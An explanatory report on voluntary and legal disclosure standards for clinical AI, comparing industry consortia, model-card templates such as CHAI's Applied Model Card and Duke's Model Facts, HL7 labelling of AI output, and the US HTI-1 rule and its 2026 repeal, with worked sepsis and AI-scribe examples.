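# Documentation, validation and interpretability standards for clinical AI: what industry consortia propose and whether they improve acceptance

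## What the standards cover and who writes them

Clinical AI is software that finds patterns in medical data and uses them to help care for patients. It can mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, draft a visit note or estimate a patient's risk of dying within a month. Drug companies use similar software to design trials and monitor manufacturing. Groups of hospitals, software vendors, drug companies and professional societies have written standards for clinical AI. These cover what developers should disclose about a model, how to test it and what explanation of its outputs users should get. Most of the standards are voluntary. They have mattered more in the United States since October 2026, when the federal government repealed its disclosure requirement for predictive tools in health record software.

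Standards writers mostly hope to make clinicians more willing to use AI. Researchers measure this as acceptance, which covers clinicians' stated trust in a tool, their intention to use it and their actual use of it. Acceptance does patients little good if the tool is wrong. Patients benefit from appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow a model's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Certifying a tool could easily raise acceptance while making reliance on it less appropriate.

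### A sepsis warning and the people who depend on it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days and early treatment helps, but its first signs (fever, a fast pulse, falling blood pressure) are common in patients who have something else. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want a model that estimates risk from the vital signs, laboratory results and medical history in the electronic record, and sends a warning when the estimate passes a set threshold.

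The hospital committee that decides whether to buy such a model needs to know what the developer built it for, which patients supplied the data, and how it would perform on the committee's own wards. Local performance is hard to predict because the share of warnings that are correct depends on how common the condition is. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags about 40 of them and about 160 patients who never develop it, one warning in five is correct. In a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model, with the same detection and false alarm rates, would give 16 correct warnings and about 165 false ones, so roughly one in eleven would be correct. The vendor can truthfully advertise to both hospitals that the model catches 80% of cases.

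A nurse who gets the warning at three in the morning has no time for any of this, but needs to know how often such warnings are right on this ward, what triggered this one, and what to do next. It also helps to know what information the model lacks. For example, a patient just back from surgery may have a racing pulse from pain, which the record may not show.

The patient will probably never hear of the warning, but one who did might ask whether the model works for people of their age or background, where their records go, and who is responsible for a missed case. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claims and whether the model is still the same product after an update. It can also collect reports of harm from many hospitals and find a pattern that no single hospital would notice.

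### Documentation, validation and interpretability

Documentation is the written record of a model's intended use (the stated purpose, patients, users and setting), the data used to build it, its test results and its known limits. The best-known form is the model card, a short, structured summary. Validation means running the finished model on patients whose outcomes are already recorded and counting how often it is right. External validation uses patients from a different place or time than those used to build the model, and local validation uses patients from the hospital that plans to use it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

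People often treat documentation, validation and interpretability as one virtue, usually called transparency, but a model can have one without the others. A developer could, for example, complete every field of a sepsis model's card and honestly report that the model misses two in three cases. This would fully meet a pure disclosure standard, which sets no minimum for performance. A committee deciding whether to adopt the model could use the card to reject it, but only if a member reads the card and recognises that the figure is poor.

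A large neural network might prove accurate in independent tests at ten hospitals even though nobody, including its developers, can trace how it got from a patient's record to a warning. That may not be reason enough for a hospital to refuse it, since doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder on the strength of trials while researchers still argue about how it works. But trials and hospital tests give average results, and a nurse who cannot see the model's reasons cannot easily tell whether a warning about a particular patient is false. Vendors often offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. Whether that ranking matches what the network actually did needs separate testing.

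A simple points score can be easy to understand and still fail at a new hospital. Suppose a hospital builds a sepsis score that adds points for fever, a fast pulse and a recent test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Any nurse can redo the sum by hand. The score works well there, partly because doctors order the lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, so the points for the test reflect their suspicion. At another hospital, every emergency patient gets the test and therefore the points, so the score produces many more warnings. A careful reader might have noticed the odd input and predicted the problem, which is a fair argument for interpretability as an aid to testing, but only a trial on the second hospital's patients would show whether the score works there.

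If a hospital could have only one of the three, validation would be the best choice. Documentation communicates the validation results to people who did not run the tests.

### Four kinds of author

Industry-led consortia are membership organisations in which companies, usually alongside hospitals and other customers, agree on good practice. They can work quickly and go into practical detail. They have no legal power, and many of their members have a commercial interest in how demanding the standards are.

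Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), follow a fixed procedure of drafts, comments and ballots. This takes years, but it produces numbered requirements that an auditor can check and a regulator can cite. Academic groups write reporting guidelines, which are checklists for researchers who publish studies. TRIPOD+AI, for example, covers papers about prediction models, such as those for sepsis. Journals enforce these checklists by asking for them at submission. The checklists apply only to scientific articles, so a vendor that never publishes can ignore them. Among the groups that write standards, only regulators can keep a product off the market or fine its maker.

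In practice the groups overlap. Health Level Seven International, a formal body that writes standards for exchanging health data, is a founding partner of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the largest consortium in the field. Two federal health officials sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until July 2024. Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, described the coalition in a slide presentation as an "industry-led, public-private partnership".

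### Who belongs to the consortia, and who pays

CHAI began in 2021 and became a nonprofit organisation in March 2024. That month, CHAI (2024) listed twenty non-profit founding partners, most of them large hospital systems such as Mayo Clinic, Stanford Medicine and Kaiser Permanente, and four companies (Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft). It now has nearly 3,000 member organisations. According to CHAI's *Who we are* page, 218 of them are health systems and 75% are industry members, about a quarter of which are startups. Far fewer people write the standards. CHAI (2026) reported just over 1,000 active working-group members during 2025, with about 15 to 80 experts at a typical meeting. Orr-Ewing lists sepsis among the groups' subjects.

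CHAI has several sources of funding. Founding health systems including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that reporters obtained for Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. It is unclear whether each pledged that sum or all of them together. PlainCharity, a website that republishes US tax data on nonprofits, lists CHAI as a "business league", the tax class of trade associations, with revenue of $2.6 million in its latest filing. Four systems paying $1.25 million each would have brought in $5 million, so the pledge was either joint or spread over several years. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on undisclosed terms, and Orr-Ewing lists several charitable foundations as supporters.

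Anyone may read CHAI's frameworks for free, but under the terms in CHAI's *Membership Information*, building commercial products on them requires a licence from CHAI, which membership includes. This gives companies that want to sell software for filling in or managing CHAI's model cards a reason to join.

Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Gizmodo for *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* that each company gets one seat in a working group and that startups outnumber the technology giants. However, the founding partners also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reports to the directors. Microsoft and Amazon have since left. Vendor influence is clearest in what CHAI asks for. Anderson said that sellers and buyers use the working groups to agree on the least disclosure that will satisfy both, such as a general description of the training data instead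 of the data themselves. This compromise is reasonable for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it also means that sellers helped set the minimum standard.

Hospitals make up nearly all of the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network (TRAIN). According to Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2024), sixteen American health systems and medical schools founded it in March 2024, with Microsoft as "technology enabling partner". They planned to share working practices, register the AI they use through an online portal, and build a common registry of outcomes, without exchanging patient data or algorithms. Microsoft did not name a funder or budget. A European arm followed with hospitals in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Italy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft's healthcare AI consortium expands*, and a large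 English hospital group joined in February 2025.

The Health AI Partnership is smaller and closer to a research project. Leaders from Duke Health, Mayo Clinic, the University of California at Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper started it in 2022 with ten healthcare organisations and four other partners. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a charity, funded the launch and a second two-year phase, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*. The partnership's staff interviewed people who run AI in hospitals and used their answers to write guides for eight decisions, starting with procurement. The partnership has since grown to more than 20 organisations.

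The groups' founders overlap. Ten of TRAIN's sixteen founding health systems were also founding partners of CHAI, and Duke helped start all three groups. Most of these health systems are big teaching hospitals with data scientists on staff. TRAIN's founders brought in two organisations that serve community and rural providers, OCHIN and TruBridge, but a small hospital is still likely to receive standards designed by much richer ones.

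Drug companies have their own industry groups. The Pistoia Alliance grew out of a meeting in Pistoia, Italy, of people from AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Pfizer. Its members, who fund it through fees, now also include software suppliers and academic groups. TransCelerate BioPharma, which ten large drug companies set up in 2012, has a narrower focus on the conduct of clinical trials. Its member companies provide the money and much of the staff. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) is a professional society of individuals, mostly engineers and quality specialists. Its income comes from dues, conferences, training and sales of its guides. All three groups deal with models that hospitals don't buy. The company that uses such a model usually also has to defend it to a regulator, so these groups write chiefly with inspectors in mind.

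### How a voluntary standard gains force

A developer may ignore a voluntary standard until a customer puts it into a contract. Hospitals have a reason to do so. Anderson told Gizmodo that the doctor and the health system, not the vendor, are ultimately liable when a model causes harm, so buyers want to know how the vendor trained it. They also want someone else to do part of the checking. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one well-funded hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. If a hospital makes a completed model card a condition of purchase, a vendor that declines loses the sale. If the vendor also warrants in the contract that the card is accurate, a false entry is a breach. How well this works depends on the buyer's bargaining power, since a large hospital system can insist on such terms but a rural clinic generally accepts the vendor's.

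Accreditation can bring AI standards to hospitals that would not have sought them out. The Joint Commission inspects and accredits American hospitals, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for payment. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with CHAI to write guidance and create a certification. More than 22,000 organisations could apply, according to HIT Consultant (2025). The certification opened in mid-2026 and is separate from accreditation, so a hospital can skip it without risking Medicare payments. It covers how a hospital governs AI, not individual products. It still affects vendors, because the playbooks that CHAI wrote to help hospitals prepare include the oversight of outside vendors, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes, and a hospital that has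 to show such oversight will ask its vendors for the documents.

Liability works more slowly. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful hospital would have done, and each side may offer published guidance as evidence. If a sepsis model missed a patient and the hospital had never tested it on its own wards, although its accreditor had recommended doing so, the patient's lawyer would certainly bring that up. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a law firm's briefing for hospital lawyers, has a section on the CHAI partnership headed "A New Standard of Care". The heading is a lawyer's forecast, and courts treat common practice as evidence without being bound by it. The forecast can still change behaviour if hospital lawyers believe it. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues are more restrained in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. They call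 the guidance non-binding, note that it matches themes in the FDA's own, and advise clients to follow the emerging consensus.

Private standards get their strongest push when a regulator adopts them, but that route is closed to CHAI for now, at least at the federal level. Officials under President Biden took up its proposal for a national network of laboratories to test health AI, and in January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services wrote that it might make rules to support such private checking. In October 2025 the department's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, publicly accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body for large technology companies and ruled out any government-backed role for it. O'Neill said that startups felt they had to join, while Anderson replied that they join to learn what their customers want. Both accounts could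 be true, because a standard that enough buyers ask for puts pressure on sellers even if nobody intends it. O'Neill cited reports from unnamed industry officials. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar complaint, but it invests in the startups concerned.

In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) describes individual states setting up sandboxes, programmes for trying out healthcare AI, while federal regulation stalls. Anderson, CHAI's CEO, said in the interview that proving the tools work is a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy.

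## What a clinical model card must disclose

The model card began outside medicine. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document to accompany any trained model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None covers what a nurse should do when a warning appears.

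The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) published a one-page medical version of the model card, the Model Facts label, in March 2020. It described Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis model. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes it as the first AI product label in healthcare. DIHI later revised the label to fit HTI-1, a federal rule that required suppliers of certified health record software to disclose 31 source attributes (items of information) about their predictive tools from January 2025. DIHI had helped to shape that rule, as the officials who wrote it had cited Duke's label several times.

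DIHI's revised template, *Model Facts*, centres on a table with a row for each group of patients: those used for training, three groups from the local hospital, one from elsewhere, and the population the model is meant for. For each group, the developer enters how common the condition is and the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients who have the condition above those who do not. The developer also enters the share of warnings that are correct when the model catches 60% of cases, and the share of cases it catches when one warning in five is correct. Moving the warning threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, so without these fixed settings a developer could report each figure at whichever threshold makes it look best.

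DIHI also separates the model from the action it prompts. The developer describes the treatment that follows a warning, cites evidence that it works, and explains how the hospital will monitor both the model and the treatment. Accurate warnings don't help patients if staff ignore them or the treatment doesn't work. Under "Discontinue use if", the developer states in advance when to stop using the model.

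### CHAI's Applied Model Card, field by field

CHAI opened a draft of its own template, the Applied Model Card, to public comment in November 2024. CHAI (2024) thanked fifteen contributors from outside its staff, eight of whom worked for technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. One came from Aidoc, which sells AI for medical imaging. Aidoc also filled in the first example card, for a model that flags suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. CHAI marked the example as still under review, but it is a useful guide to how a cooperative developer interprets the fields.

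The card opens with the product's name, the developer, a contact for reporting problems, the release stage and date, the version, the countries where it is available and any regulatory approval. A short summary follows, then a section on uses and directions. In that section, the developer explains whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical management, whether a person must oversee it, who should use it, for which patients, and where its use is discouraged. Aidoc, for example, limited its tool to prioritising adult scans taken without contrast dye and warned that the preview image is not for diagnosis, which is specific enough that a hospital could check its own practice against it.

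The warnings cover known risks and limitations, known biases or ethical considerations, and the level of clinical risk. CHAI's instructions for the biases field are identical to those for out-of-scope uses and do not mention bias. Aidoc entered "None" in that field, although it reported elsewhere on the card that it had no information on the race of the patients in its test.

In the longest part, "Trust Ingredients", the developer describes the output, the type of model, any general-purpose model it is built on, the source and type of the input data, and whether those data are real or synthetic. For the training data, CHAI asks for the rules for including and excluding patients, the patients' demographic make-up, and how well the data match the setting where hospitals will use the tool. The developer must also say whether the model's inputs include any of nine characteristics, such as race,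 language, sex or date of birth. Aidoc reported more than 10,000 scans for training, tuning and validation combined and described the range of sites, but kept the names of its partner hospitals and the exact size of its training sets confidential.

The next fields, bias mitigation and maintenance, are free text. In the bias field, Aidoc wrote at length about diverse data and subgroup testing but gave no subgroup results. CHAI's maintenance field asks how often the developer checks accuracy and fairness, including on local data, how it updates the model, and how it corrects problems. Aidoc replied that a team monitors performance around the clock, but gave no performance threshold at which it would act. The card also has fields for security certificates and for features that help users understand an output, such as heat maps or confidence indicators.

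The card has separate fields for funding, third-party components and the people consulted during design. CHAI asks for specific names of those consulted where possible, but Aidoc listed physicians, health system administrators and patient groups. Aidoc described its model as self-funded. The card ends with references to trials and publications, the tool's reimbursement status, and a statement of whether the developer recommends telling patients about the tool or asking for their consent.

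Most of the numbers belong under "Key Metrics", which has three columns: one for usefulness, usability and efficacy; one for fairness and equity; and one for safety and reliability. In each column, the developer gives the goal of the measurement, the result, an interpretation, the type of test, the test data and the reasons for testing that way. CHAI wants quantitative results but lets the developer choose the metric and sets no pass mark. Aidoc, for example, reported in the safety column that its product took an average of 33.5 seconds to notify the clinician, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier product.

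For usefulness, Aidoc reported that the model caught 96.15% of bleeds and correctly cleared 94.83% of scans without one, in 220 cases from five American sites. Those percentages fit 104 scans with a bleed and 116 without. With nearly half of the patients having a bleed, about 94% of the model's flags were correct. That share would be lower where bleeds are rarer, at about two in three if 10% of scans showed a bleed. Aidoc named the share of correct flags as a secondary measure but gave no figure for it on the card, though it linked to the FDA's summary of the study.

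The entry for the type of test can also leave unclear whether the test was external or internal. CHAI's four types include both, and internal tests use patients from the same population as the training data. Aidoc wrote that it had run a retrospective, blinded, multicentre study, which leaves open whether any of the five sites had also supplied training scans. In the fairness column it reported no statistically significant difference by age, gender or location, but with about 100 bleeds the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

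CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) marks none of these fields as required, and it labels eight of them "if applicable" or "if available". The only legal requirement came from HTI-1, whose matching paragraphs CHAI printed beside many fields in its instructions. That requirement ended with the repeal in October 2026.

A company that already has the documentation can complete the card quickly. Aidoc took three to four hours, using documents it had already submitted to the FDA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. A developer that has never submitted a product to a regulator would probably need longer, and might discover that it had not done some of the tests the card covers.

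The card's fields seem to have changed little, if at all, since November 2024. CHAI put the files on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025. In March 2025, 36 health systems and vendors agreed to start using the card, according to CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025). Developers can now fill it in through an interactive form on CHAI's public registry. But in November 2026, CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the page that hosts the current files, still labeled them a draft and gave Aidoc's card as the completed example. It also still presented CHAI's card as a way to satisfy HTI-1.

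### The same sepsis model on two cards

Suppose a developer has tested the sepsis model on 20,000 admissions to a hospital that supplied no training data. Of these patients, 1,000 developed sepsis. The model flagged 800 of them, along with 3,200 patients who never developed it. Both cards below describe this invented model, use CHAI's fields, and contain no false statements.

| Field | Candid card | Evasive card |
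|---|---|---|
| Intended use and workflow | Warns the ward nurse when the estimated risk of sepsis passes a set threshold. The nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor. | Supports early recognition of sepsis, in conjunction with professional judgement. |
| Targeted patients | Adults on general wards. | Hospitalised patients. |
| Out-of-scope uses | Never tested on children, maternity patients or intensive care. Many false warnings in the two days after surgery. | Not a substitute for clinical judgement. |
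| Known risks and limitations | Misses one case in five. Four warnings in five are false. In a third of the correct ones, a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. | As with any predictive tool, false positives and false negatives may occur. |
| Known biases | Catches fewer cases in patients over 80. | None known. |
| Development data | 61,000 admissions to two teaching hospitals in one city, 2018 to 2022, with a table of age, sex, race and language. | A large and diverse dataset from leading institutions. Further details are proprietary. |
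| Usefulness: result | Caught 800 of 1,000 cases (80%). 800 of 4,000 warnings were correct (20%). | AUC of 0.90. |
| Usefulness: type of test and data | External. 20,000 admissions to a third hospital in 2023, of which 5% had sepsis. | Retrospective validation study in a large hospital population. |
| Fairness: result | Caught 180 of 250 cases (72%) in patients over 80. No data on race at the test hospital. | No statistically significant difference between men and women. |
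| Ongoing maintenance | Monthly count of correct and missed warnings at each site. Review if fewer than 15% of warnings are correct. | Continuous monitoring and regular updates. |
| Funding | Venture capital. The test hospital owns shares in the company. | Privately funded. |

An evasive developer can fill in every box on the model card and still mislead buyers. The most misleading entry is probably the AUC. An AUC of 0.90 sounds excellent, but when only one patient in twenty has sepsis, four in five warnings can be false. A statistician on the purchasing committee would ask for the figures the card leaves out, but a small hospital may have no statistician. The timing of the warnings is even easier to omit because CHAI's card has no field for it, whereas Duke's label has one for the time of prediction.

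Duke's table would also make the evasion harder. This model catches 80% of cases when one warning in five is correct, so 80% goes in the last numerical column. At a hospital where sepsis is less common, the developer would have to raise the threshold to keep one warning in five correct, which would lower the entry. A developer could still leave the cell empty, but the committee would see that the figure was missing.

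Vendors have a reason to write vague model cards unless buyers reject vague ones, and CHAI's template does little to change that. If a contract makes the card a warranty, a hospital can measure whether the model catches 80% of cases and complain if it does not, but it cannot hold the vendor to a promise to support early recognition.

A precise figure can also mislead a hospital that reads only what the developer reports. In *SMART*, Lohachab, a computer scientist at Maastricht University, writing with Jung and colleagues (2026), cites the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of health record software. The developer gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent test found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

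### Cards that software can read

SMART, Lohachab and colleagues' own template, has seven sections. The performance section lists the developer's claimed results beside results from evaluation and gives the status of each. Their example card is for a model that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. It gives a claimed AUC of 0.78 and marks the validated figures as pending, so a buyer can see at once that the validation evidence is missing. The card also requires the developer to revalidate the model if its AUC falls below 0.72 or if the share of patients with the outcome shifts by more than 10%.

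The card is a structured file, so software can check, search and compare its entries. SMART describes patients with codes from OMOP, a shared data format and vocabulary for health records. A hospital that stores its records in the same format could run the developer's patient definition on its own database to see how closely its patients resemble those in the training data. This comparison is much more useful than a statement that the training data were diverse.

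Lohachab and colleagues also wanted to stop vendors from rewriting old claims unnoticed. One person writes the card, another reviews it and a third publishes it. At each step, the software stores a digital fingerprint of the file on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can change. Anyone can then check a card against its fingerprint. The researchers simulated five attacks by a system operator with special privileges. The software blocked four, and the fifth left a public trace. But a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has altered the card since the fingerprint was stored. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has to confirm the validated figures independently. Their example uses illustrative values on a test network.

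People usually fill in model cards by hand after they have finished the model, which is slow and prone to error. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos et al., 2025) describes software that records the information while developers work. It logs the version of each dataset, the training settings, the software libraries and the final test scores, and gives each model an identity that others can verify. It can also record who outlined the tumours on the training images and their years of experience. The team used it in a European project on prostate cancer with scans from more than 14,300 patients.

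With such a log, the evasive sepsis developer would struggle to present an internal test as more rigorous than it was, at least to an auditor who could read the log. But developers still write the model's purpose, risks and any ethical concerns by hand, and much of the harm from vague language occurs in those entries. Kalokyri and colleagues had not yet added monitoring of models after deployment. They call the tool open source, but at the time of writing only project members could access the code.

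SMART and the Passport document the model, while *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the health data standards body HL7, covers the labelling of AI output in the patient's record. A clinician may find a result or a sentence there without knowing that software wrote it. The guide builds on FHIR, a standard that divides a record into small units, such as one test result or one care plan. A system must attach a short code to every unit that AI has produced or changed. The code does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician checked the output. Systems can also record which model was involved, what instructions and data it received and who reviewed the output, and can link to the model card, but these additions are optional.

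HL7 does not prescribe the card's contents. An August draft of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* (2025) outlined a card with five fields, all optional. The later version accepts cards in the format of either CHAI or Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and favours neither. An HL7 example attaches Aidoc's card twice, as a PDF for people and as a structured file for software.

The optional details matter most when a model goes wrong. HL7 gives the example of a search for everything a faulty model has written, excluding the work of an unaffected one. A hospital could use such a search to find and correct the records only if its systems had saved those details. With the mandatory code alone, the search would return everything that involved AI. The scheme also relies on honest labelling, since HL7 leaves it to the system that produces the data to declare that AI was involved. The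 first formal vote on the guide had closed by the end of January 2026, when CHAI (2026) reported that the project team was revising the guide. HL7's later working copies still carry a notice that they are not an authorised publication.

### Cards for radiotherapy and for language models

Radiotherapy departments use AI to outline organs and tumours on scans and to plan radiation doses. Small differences in how a hospital takes its scans can affect the results, but general model card templates have no field for them. Sixteen specialists from thirteen institutions therefore wrote a model card for radiotherapy. The card, described in *AID-RT* (Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, 2026), has 198 fields, 131 of them required. For each performance figure, the developer must give the mean, range and standard deviation, describe how it was calculated and name the body part it applies to.

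The AID-RT group had one member from industry and deliberately kept other vendors out until the fourth of five rounds of review, so that clinicians and researchers could first decide what they wanted to know. The vendors then asked to make some required fields optional to protect proprietary information. The original group voted on a compromise that made contact details and some of the model's architecture optional, but developers must still disclose the scan settings in the training data and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. CHAI involved vendors from the start, and its template has no required fields. Other differences between the groups may explain this, but bringing most vendors in late does seem to have protected AID-RT's requirements.

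A completed card can easily exceed ten pages, and Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite research in which non-experts found long documents harder to interpret and less trustworthy. They built a web form with drop-down menus, and suggest that future versions could put a summary above the detail. They also expect the vendor to describe the model and each hospital to add its own test results, in a section that users can repeat for every new site. Those results would fill the largest gap in a vendor's card, if hospitals were willing to publish them.

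Some standards writers would object that a required field guarantees little, because people interpret the same question differently. AID-RT offers some evidence for this, describing a study in which six researchers scored ten radiotherapy papers with two existing checklists and agreed no more often than chance would predict. Those checklists were for judging research papers, and some of their questions were ambiguous or asked several things at once. People should answer more consistently when a field takes only a number or an item from a fixed list, but most of AID-RT's fields still accept free text.

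Language models need different disclosures because their output is harder to check. A sepsis model gives a probability, which is easy to compare with what happened, but a model that summarises a patient's history can invent a diagnosis, leave out an allergy, or get every fact right and still make the important one hard to find. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card for such models called TeMLM. Besides the usual fields, the developer states which decisions the model may inform, which it must never automate, and who has to check its work. The main results need confidence intervals, which give the range of values compatible with the data. Models that write text also need an audit of inventions, omissions and unsafe summaries. A governance section covers what will trigger an update and how to return to an earlier version.

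The proposal suits the problem well, but its worked example leaves out the hardest case, a model that writes text. Imanov and colleagues filled in the card for a small model that removes identifying details from notes and assigns billing codes, using 498,000 synthetic notes. They advise validating such a model on real clinical data before deploying it.

### An AI scribe that keeps changing

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a vendor builds one on a general language model from another company, which updates the model every month. The scribe has at least three layers. The first is the general model. The second is what the vendor adds, which includes speech recognition, written instructions for the model and templates for different kinds of note. The third is the hospital's choice of settings and of who checks the drafts. An error in a note could come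 from any of these layers.

CHAI's card describes the finished product in its clinical setting, and CHAI excludes general models that have no specific medical use. The vendor names the underlying model and its version in one field and gives the supplier's contact details in another. This is the right level of description for a hospital, because the vendor's instructions and templates affect the note as much as the model does. But the vendor may know very little about the underlying model, and may be unable to describe the patients or texts in the training data because the supplier has not disclosed them.

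AID-RT instead asks for a separate card for each model in an application that contains several, though it defines a model as the whole chain from input to usable output. A scribe would then need one card for speech recognition and one for the language model. If a developer has adapted an existing model, AID-RT also has a field for that model's own card, so a reader could trace the earlier models as far back as their suppliers have published cards. Barragán-Montero and colleagues call it an open question how well their AID-RT card will suit general-purpose models.

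Deciding when the card expires is harder. CHAI recommends revising the card when the uses and directions change, someone discovers a new risk, key metrics change significantly, or the model's structure changes. It counts a change of the underlying model as structural, giving GPT-4 and Llama as examples, but does not say whether a monthly update to the same model also counts. The vendor could reasonably argue either way. The metrics trigger does not settle the matter, because nobody knows that performance has changed until someone repeats the test, and CHAI leaves the timing of repeat tests to the vendor and the hospital. CHAI also suggests that hospitals ask for a new card every year, but with monthly updates the scribe's card could be a dozen versions out of date by then.

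Suppose the vendor tests the scribe in March and finds that it leaves out a current medicine in 2 of 100 notes. In April the supplier updates the language model, and the scribe starts leaving one out in 6 of 100. The vendor has not changed its own software, so the product's version number stays the same and the card still gives the March figure. Some updates will improve the scribe, but they would also make the card's figure wrong.

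The safest rule would be to treat the performance figures as out of date whenever the underlying model, the vendor's instructions or the templates change, until the vendor has repeated its tests. Retesting need not take long if the vendor keeps a fixed set of recorded consultations and runs each new version on them. The model's supplier would have to announce its updates and let the vendor stay on the old version until the tests are done. A hospital could ask the vendor to secure both commitments in its contract with the supplier.

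SMART's rules would make the history of such a product clear but cumbersome. A vendor that substantially changes a model must permanently withdraw the old card before issuing a new one. If the April update went badly and the vendor returned to the March model, it would have to issue a third card because it could not reinstate the March one.

If the scribe's software used HL7's optional record to store the language model's version with every note, hospital staff could find the notes from the bad weeks in April and check their medicine lists. With only the mandatory code, they would know that AI had helped write a note but not which version.

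## Legal duties to disclose, and the US repeal of 2026

A vendor gains little by admitting a model's weaknesses to a hospital that has not asked about them. HTI-1 made suppliers of certified health record software disclose the 31 source attributes whether or not a customer asked. The government repealed that duty, effective 28 December 2026, partly because officials doubted that clinicians read the disclosures.

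### What HTI-1 required

The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services that oversees the certification of health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so large suppliers effectively need it. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*. ONC published HTI-1 in January 2024 and moved its effective date from February to 11 March, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. Hospitals began to receive software that met the new requirements at the start of 2025.

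HTI-1 covered software that learns patterns from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output to support a decision, such as a sepsis warning or readmission risk score. A record software company had to supply the attributes for any such model it included in its certified product. Nobody had to supply them for a model that a hospital built itself or bought separately from a startup, although the record software had to let selected hospital staff enter the same information.

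The 31 attributes fell into nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the developer had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; source of funding; meaning of the output; type of output, such as a prediction or a recommendation |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; role in the decision, such as informing or replacing clinical management |
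| Cautions | 2 | Tasks, situations and patients to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development data | 4 | Rules for including and excluding patients; any use of nine characteristics, such as race or sex, as inputs; how well the data represent patients with those characteristics; relevance to the intended setting |
| Fairness | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; approach to reducing bias |
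| External validation | 4 | Source of the outside data; who ran the test; make-up of the patients; how the test worked |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on data from the same source as the training data; accuracy and fairness on outside data; references to studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness over time; accuracy and fairness on local data |
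| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems |

Much of CHAI's model card follows this list, but the legal requirements also had gaps. ONC did not specify how to measure accuracy or set a minimum. A developer with no results from outside or local data could mark those attributes as unavailable. The evasive sepsis developer could probably have met the performance requirement by reporting its AUC of 0.90, even though four in five of the model's warnings were false.

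Developers also had to analyse each predictive tool they supplied for problems with its accuracy, reliability, fairness, safety, security and privacy, among other things. They had to take steps to reduce those risks and set rules for how they acquired and used data. They had to publish a summary of these practices and keep both the practices and the attributes up to date. This part of HTI-1 could improve a tool even if no customer read the summary, because a developer that looks for faults in its sepsis model may fix them.

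### The case for compulsory disclosure

ONC expected the attributes to help patients through a chain of four steps:

1. Developers disclose useful facts about their models.
2. Hospitals and clinicians read them.
3. The readers choose more accurate models, or use the ones they have more sensibly.
4. Patients get better care.

ONC quantified the result for two examples, sepsis and hospital admissions that good outpatient care could have prevented. It estimated that hospitals' wider use of more sensitive sepsis models, which catch more cases, would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

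A disclosure rule can fail at any step, but it can help even if some hospitals and clinicians don't respond. If 80% of developers disclosed something useful, a quarter of hospitals read it, and a third of those then chose differently, the rule would change the decision at about one hospital in fifteen. For an illness as common and deadly as sepsis, that could still do a lot of good, provided the new choices are better. A more sensitive model may simply have a lower warning threshold, which also produces more false alarms.

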